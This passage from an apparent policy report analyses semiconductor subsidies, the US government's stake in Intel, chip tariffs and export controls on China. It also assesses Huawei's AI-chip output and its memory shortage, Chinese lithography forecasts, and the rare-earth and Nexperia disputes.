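The totals are not directly comparable, since a loan costs a government much less than a grant of the same size. South Korea's support mostly goes to companies that already have their main factories there, rather like the Dutch package for ASML's home region. Japan and Germany had to attract a foreign company, so they paid for much of the construction.

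Intel negotiated a larger subsidy from Germany but never built the factories it was meant to fund. Germany had offered €6.8 billion for two factories in Magdeburg, and raised this to €9.9 billion in June 2023 after Intel said that energy and construction had become more expensive. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. No other government had outbid Germany, but Intel was losing money and had too few customers for the factories. Germany lost mainly time, because it had not yet paid the subsidy.

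One state's tariff threats may also weaken the effect of another's subsidies. In July 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC was delaying its second Japanese factory partly to invest in the United States ahead of possible tariffs. TSMC's C.C. Wei had blamed the delay on traffic around the site. If the newspaper was right, Japan's grant secured a commitment to build the factory but gave Japan little control over the timing.

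### How Washington got a tenth of Intel

Intel was in a weak position in 2025. It had lost $18.8 billion the year before, and the government was holding back most of its grant. In August, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and Trump later said he had asked for 10% of the company at that meeting.

A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then made the offer. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers in which Shapiro warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The minutes record that the directors found the economic terms unattractive, but they approved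 the deal two days later.

The papers come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, who says the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the arrangement. The court had scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, reports that the US government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. All the money came from awards Intel had already won. About $5.7 billion was the rest of its CHIPS Act grant, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares and that they were worth about $11 billion.

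The government did give something up. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions that Commerce removed from the original grant:

| Subject | Original grant | After the share deal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Intel had to reach project milestones to be paid | No milestones |
| Profits | Intel shared cash flow above set thresholds | No sharing |
| Workforce | Intel had to follow agreed policies | Only what the law requires |
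| China and other restricted countries | Limits on expansion, joint research and licensing | Unchanged |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Intel could not use grant money for them | Unchanged |

Becoming a shareholder in Intel gave the government more wealth but less say over the company's factories. When it gave grants, it could withhold money until Intel built something. When it took shares, it paid $5.7 billion at once, after Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.9 billion on eligible projects.

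### What the shares let the government do

Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must vote as the board recommends, except where a vote would break the deal, damage Intel's relationship with the government or stop Intel from meeting its obligations. It therefore has to side with managers in most of their disputes with investors.

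The deal also discourages Intel from selling its factories. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, and they expire after five years. At $57.40 a share, Intel's price on 27 November 2026, the government would gain about $9 billion from using them, at the other shareholders' expense. But Intel would be most tempted to sell the foundry if the business were failing, and the warrants would not discourage a sale if Intel's shares were then worth less than $20, as they might be.

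The terms for the military money favour the government in another way. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining shares for free. For each unpaid $20, it could pay and get a whole share, or not pay and eventually get half a share. Not paying would be the better deal financially if the share price were below $40, although the military would presumably still want the chips.

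The government seems to have kept the shares. The agreement barred it from selling for a year, and since late August 2026 it has been able to sell only through broad public offerings. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the stake at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. Trump said in July that "we made 60 or $70 billion", but the gain had never exceeded about $52 billion. By late November, TechSpot valued the stake at close to $25 billion. These figures count all 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow.

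Even after the fall, the paper gain of about $16 billion was far more than the old profit-sharing clause could have brought in. Nobody could have counted on that gain in August 2025, because the shares, unlike the clause, could have lost the government money.

Washington may also have helped Intel find partners. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel less than a month after the government's deal, while Nvidia needed export licences. Jensen Huang said the administration had played no part. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because the two companies planned to develop processors together. The timing makes political pressure plausible, but Shapiro's remark about customers is better evidence of what officials thought they could offer.

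The administration has found it easier to get shares from companies that need money. In December 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines, in return for equity. But the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that TSMC executives had discussed returning the company's American subsidies if Washington asked for shares. An official told the newspaper that the government was not seeking stakes in companies such as TSMC and Micron that were increasing their American investments. TSMC could afford to give up $6.6 billion, but Intel probably could not have given up $8.9 billion.

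### Tariffs and the price of an exemption

The US government collects its 25% share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China through the Section 232 tariff of January 2026, but it charges the tariff on few other chips, mainly because of the exemption for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and charged the tariff on almost none of them. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

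The January proclamation also outlined a second phase, a broader tariff on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, with a discount called a tariff offset for companies that invested in American production. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September the commerce secretary promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs. He gave no rate or starting date, and the broader tariff had apparently not taken effect by early December. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026) reports that a separate measure in August put price floors and a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, which comes mainly from China and is a raw material for chips and solar panels.

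Taiwan's deal with Washington shows how officials can exchange tariff exemptions for investment. It lets a company import chips duty-free in proportion to the American capacity it is building. South Korea has a vaguer promise of equal treatment, and Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, notes that this means parity, not an exemption. If Washington later gives Taiwan a better deal, Seoul can ask for the same one.

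It is hard to tell how much investment the tariff threat has produced. SK Hynix broke ground on a memory packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026, days before Lutnick's remarks, but it had announced the project in April 2024, before Trump returned to office. Solidigm abandoned its much larger plan for New York even though Lutnick had threatened memory makers with a 100% tariff. TSMC's latest increase is the investment most likely to have resulted from the threat, though the company also had more American orders than it could fill.

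American companies would bear much of the cost of a broad tariff, which makes the threat less believable. Trump said in August 2025 that chips would face a tariff of about 100% unless their makers were building in the United States, but five months later he imposed the narrow 25% tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents big technology companies, that extending this tariff to data centres, which are exempt, would cost the economy $90 billion a year. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but its members are paying for the AI build-out, and officials who want that to continue have good reason to keep the exemption.

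The Commerce Department was supposed to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, to help Trump decide whether to change the tariff. It had published nothing by late August. Leaving the exemption unsettled may be useful to the government, because it gives companies planning data centres or factories a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but the uncertainty also makes those investments riskier.

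### Pledges and spending

On 4 December 2026, Wei and Trump attended a groundbreaking at TSMC's campus in Arizona. KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Wei announced an additional $100 billion investment and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei meant the $100 billion it had already announced in July, so the total remained $265 billion. A White House official nevertheless repeated the higher figure, according to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026).

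Neither number measures how much TSMC has spent. The completed campus would have 12 factories and packaging plants, but only one was producing chips by October. A president benefits immediately from a large announcement, so he has as much reason as the company to favour big totals.

A grant with milestones lets a state measure progress better than Taiwan's tariff deal does. Intel had to certify $7.9 billion of spending before it got its money, although that was a small part of the more than $100 billion it had once planned to invest in the United States. Under Taiwan's deal, the import allowance is largest while a factory is still under construction, so officials have to check that the company is really building, and at a reasonable speed.

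### Does a state protect the firms it pays?

The American grants offer little evidence that putting money into a company makes a government reluctant to hurt it. In May 2024, seven weeks after announcing a provisional award of $8.5 billion to Intel, the Commerce Department revoked the company's licence to sell laptop processors to Huawei. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all had grant agreements when the department withdrew their standing permission to import American tools into China.

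The Intel stake might be different, because the government now loses money when Intel's shares fall. But $25 billion is little more than the federal government spends in a day. The embarrassment to Trump if the shares collapsed may matter more, since he has boasted about the profit. He stopped calling for Tan to resign after they met, although that was before the government owned any shares. The government's willingness to impose a costly export restriction on Intel has not been publicly tested since it acquired the stake.

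Officials can also protect a company without owning any of it. The United States held no stake in Nvidia when Trump, who had the wider stock market to worry about, helped bring back Jensen Huang. Taiwan's government does own part of TSMC, but it collects far more from the company in taxes than in dividends. A state's reluctance to hurt a firm probably depends more on how much of its economy relies on the firm than on whether it holds shares.

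Owning shares may have a stronger effect on how a government treats the firm's competitors. Every $10 rise in Intel's share price adds $4.3 billion to the value of the US government's stake. The department that holds the shares also employs officials who could raise that price by steering customers away from TSMC or taxing imports of its chips. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could expose it to new restrictions abroad, including foreign subsidy laws. It earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States.

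## Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

A government that bans chip exports may create rival suppliers abroad, because the customers it cuts off need somebody else to buy from. Once those customers have a good enough alternative, the government can no longer threaten them by withholding chips. Critics of export controls argue that each restriction pushes China closer to that point, so the United States loses its leverage by using it.

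Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would have pursued that goal whatever Washington allowed it to buy. They argue that continued sales would only have made China stronger in the meantime.

Both sides may be partly right. Suppose China could match a foreign machine by 2040 if it kept buying the machine freely, but a ban in 2025 would make it work harder and succeed by 2035. The ban would keep the machine out of China for ten years, but the supplier's government would lose the leverage it could have had from 2035 to 2040. An official who expects AI to change the balance of power soon would probably accept that trade, while one who wants influence over China in the late 2030s might not.

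### Beijing wanted substitutes before its companies did

China's government started early. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the lithography company SMEE was part of a state research programme from its founding in 2002, and the "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015.

Chinese chipmakers were much less keen than Beijing to buy Chinese tools. SMEE sold almost none of its machines, because a factory that could buy from ASML got more working chips by doing so. A toolmaker without customers finds it hard to improve, since it needs a factory to run thousands of wafers through its machines and report the faults. Export controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers that Beijing had struggled to find for them. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) relays a report that the Chinese memory maker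 YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened. By itself, that correlation is weak evidence that the controls caused the change, because Chinese spending and demand for AI chips were also rising. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese toolmakers gained eight percentage points of the dry etching tool market between 2019 and 2024, a period that began well before the broad controls. YMTC's change of suppliers is better evidence, because the company could have bought Chinese tools before 2022 but mostly chose not to.

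### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Huawei leads the Chinese effort to replace Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a September estimate by Epoch AI that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million chips. Epoch AI equates Huawei's output to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

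Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. The gap with the B300 is smaller per dollar. If the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. These comparisons use published specifications, but Nvidia's better software probably widens its lead in practice.

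Epoch AI reached the figure of 1.5 million by working out how much memory Huawei could get:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply | 750,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the United States banned the sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stock in 2026. As with ASML's immersion machines, expecting a ban gave China a reason to buy early, and those purchases delayed the ban's effect by more than a year.

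After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei gets about two-thirds of CXMT's HBM and uses no other kind of memory. That is a pessimistic case for Huawei, because half of its chips in 2026 use slower memory and it could keep making such chips.

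Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case, in which China's production of HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. By 2030, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors would hold it back more than the shortage of memory.

SMIC, the foundry that makes those processors, does not publish its yields for them. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei has since made its chips easier to produce by reducing each piece of silicon from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the simplest estimate of yield is:

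Yield = e^(−A × D)

The share of chips that work depends on their area and the number of defects per unit of area. If 40% of a factory's 665-square-millimetre dies work, about 58% of its 400-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. This is only an illustration, partly because TSMC made many of the older dies, but it shows that a higher yield at SMIC may not mean that its manufacturing has improved. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting.

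### How close is a Chinese lithography machine?

SMIC has trouble catching up because it cannot buy EUV machines. Reuters reported in late 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. TrendForce gave the same account in September 2026.

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a separate light source, developed by the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, that is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources had to reach about 250 watts before chipmakers used them for mass production.

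China's announcements of EUV progress may be partly a bargaining tactic. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that Beijing may want to persuade Washington that the controls are useless. Companies that want to sell to China have a similar reason to exaggerate its progress.

China is further along with immersion DUV machines, the older type that SMIC uses. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing them. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the company had delivered its first five, which chip factories were testing. The company reportedly plans to build about 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the current pace of five a year with ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines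 between 2021 and 2024, and the company would need about nine years to build that many at 20 a year.

Forecasts differ partly because they define success differently:

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, an investment bank (reported September 2026) | High-volume production of the machines in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Machines not yet ready for commercial use by 2030 |
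| AI Futures Project (2026) | Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips in the late 2030s |

UBS relied partly on a surge in Chinese patents and judged that China was about where ASML had been in 2004. The AI Futures Project based its dates on how long ASML took. For example, it matched the Chinese EUV prototype to machines that ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after that, in 2020, and the same interval would have China making them in 2037 to 2039.

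The AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former staff and take apart its older machines, but it lacks suppliers as experienced as Zeiss and Trumpf. AI may also make ASML's history a poor guide, because ASML's engineers had no AI systems to write control software or run simulations. The forecast treats AI's possible effect as a large source of uncertainty, and that effect is a good reason to expect the Chinese machines somewhat earlier than ASML's history suggests.

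### How much of China's AI computing is domestic?

Huawei makes few chips by world standards, but it already has a large share of the Chinese market. In 2025, Chinese companies shipped nearly 41% of the AI accelerators sold in China and Nvidia shipped 55%, according to an IDC report described in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%. The five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47%, and smaller ones probably brought the domestic share to about half.

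Other figures for the same market vary widely. The investment bank Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share would be only about 8% in 2026, according to TrendForce. Huawei's Eric Xu said at the end of September that the Ascend was already outselling Nvidia's chips in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). In the first half of the year, however, Nvidia shipped more accelerators than Huawei, 678,000 to 572,000, by IDC's count.

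These figures count chips, so they are a poor measure of computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not identify the Nvidia models it had counted. At Epoch AI's average for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, but about twice Huawei's total if they were all as powerful as the H100. Few licensed H200s had reached China by June, so the true figure depends on how many of Nvidia's chips were weaker models and how many, if any, were smuggled powerful ones.

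The chips that China already had also matter. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a median estimate that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts Western chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts the total at about 2.7 million.

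Chinese chips do better at running AI models than at training them (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete the training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Rare earths and Nexperia

China has chokepoints of its own. The International Energy Agency estimates that it did about 90% of the world's rare earth refining in 2024. These metals go into strong magnets for motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford ran out of magnets and had to close its Chicago car factory for a week.

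Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to approve magnet exports faster. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 were part of the same deal.

On 9 October, China went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products, including some advanced chips, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce before the 0.1% rule had taken effect, so China won concessions before foreign buyers had much experience of the rule.

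The Nexperia dispute began during the same weeks. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him.

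The Dutch government acted a day after the United States issued its rule on companies at least half owned by Entity List firms. The rule covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was on the list. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. The chips cost only pennies and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers need months to test and approve a replacement, so Nexperia's factories were a chokepoint for a few months.

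| Dispute | What China conceded | What the other side conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, summer 2025 | Faster licences for magnets | The US lifted its restriction on design software |
| Rare earths, autumn 2025 | Suspended the October rules for a year, but kept those of April | The US suspended its rule on companies owned by listed ones for a year and cut a 20% tariff to 10% |
| Nexperia, November 2025 | Allowed exports for civilian use | The Netherlands suspended its order, but the chief executive stayed suspended |

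Nobody won the Nexperia dispute outright. The company's European and Chinese operations stopped cooperating, and the European side stopped supplying the silicon wafers that the Chinese factories needed.

China's earlier use of rare earths suggests that a chokepoint can survive being used. In 2010, Chinese shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan then helped finance the Australian producer Lynas and reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. But prices fell once Chinese supplies returned, and the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. In 2025, China could still stop a car factory in Chicago by restricting rare earth exports.

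The United States has since tried to prevent a repeat. In July 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which took over Molycorp's mine, a minimum price for ten years. China's chipmakers have similar protection. American controls have kept out their strongest competitors for years at a time, and when Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing itself restricted imports of the H200.

### Who pays, and when?

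A company loses revenue as soon as its government bans a sale. In October 2025, the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials said the rule extending export restrictions to companies owned by restricted ones would reduce its revenue by $600 million over the following year. It spends about an eighth of its revenue on research, so a proportional cut would have taken roughly $75 million out of its research budget.

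If a foreign supplier is blocked from selling to China, its Chinese competitors would get some of the orders it loses, and the research money that comes with them. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Chinese chip factories will spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026 and $61 billion in 2028. Each tenth of that spending that shifts to domestic toolmakers would give them about $4.4 billion in 2026 and $6.1 billion in 2028. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that demand on this scale lets companies cut costs and pay for research, and that no single Western market can match it.

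The loss is less serious for Nvidia. Jensen Huang values the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year, equal to about 11% of Nvidia's annualized sales in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia had more customers elsewhere than it could supply, so the lost sales probably did not reduce its research much.

The controls also hurt China's companies, which get slower chips at higher prices. China's chip designers bear some of the risk of replacing Nvidia. Caixin Global (2026) reports that unsold stock at three of them swelled in the first half of 2026, and that they could lose heavily if orders slow or newer models replace the chips.

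A state's loss of leverage does not appear in any accounts and may take a decade to become apparent. The president who imposes a control gets credit for being tough on China, while later presidents find that the threat no longer works. Governments may therefore use chokepoints more than their long-term interests justify. Companies press for fewer controls, but they do so based on their own lost sales, which can be large even when the country loses little leverage.

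### Did the controls cost the United States its lead?

Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that the United States has since lost its edge there (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The 95% is his own figure, but IDC's counts confirm that Nvidia's share has been falling fast. Eric Xu of Huawei partly agrees about the cause, saying in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* that export controls forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain.

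Nvidia would probably have lost some of that share anyway. Alibaba and Baidu were designing AI chips before 2022, as Google was in the United States. Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip, made by TSMC, in 2019. Without American controls, Huawei might now be selling much better chips made in TSMC's newest factories, though SMIC would have had less reason to improve.

Supporters of the controls care more about how much computing power each country has. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei's published plans showed it falling further behind. He estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 fits that trend. By this measure, the United States still has a very large lead, and the controls have helped preserve it by keeping HBM and EUV machines out of China.

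Huang and McGuire could therefore both be right, since Huang is talking about sales in China and McGuire about production. They disagree more directly about what would happen if Nvidia sold more there. Huang expects American chips to displace Huawei's. But Huawei is short of memory and can probably sell every good chip it makes, so for now most of Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. That would change if CXMT made enough memory to end the shortage.

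Huang's case is stronger on software. Epoch AI says Nvidia improves its programming tools by learning from the faults that leading AI companies find. It thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei if a lack of Nvidia chips makes them use Huawei's Ascend chips. Better software would also help Huawei abroad. The company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but it has few chips to spare for them yet.

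Lifting the controls would no longer be enough to restore Nvidia's old position. Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan, or $294 billion, on data centres over five years, and expects domestic companies to supply at least 80% of the core technology, including chips.
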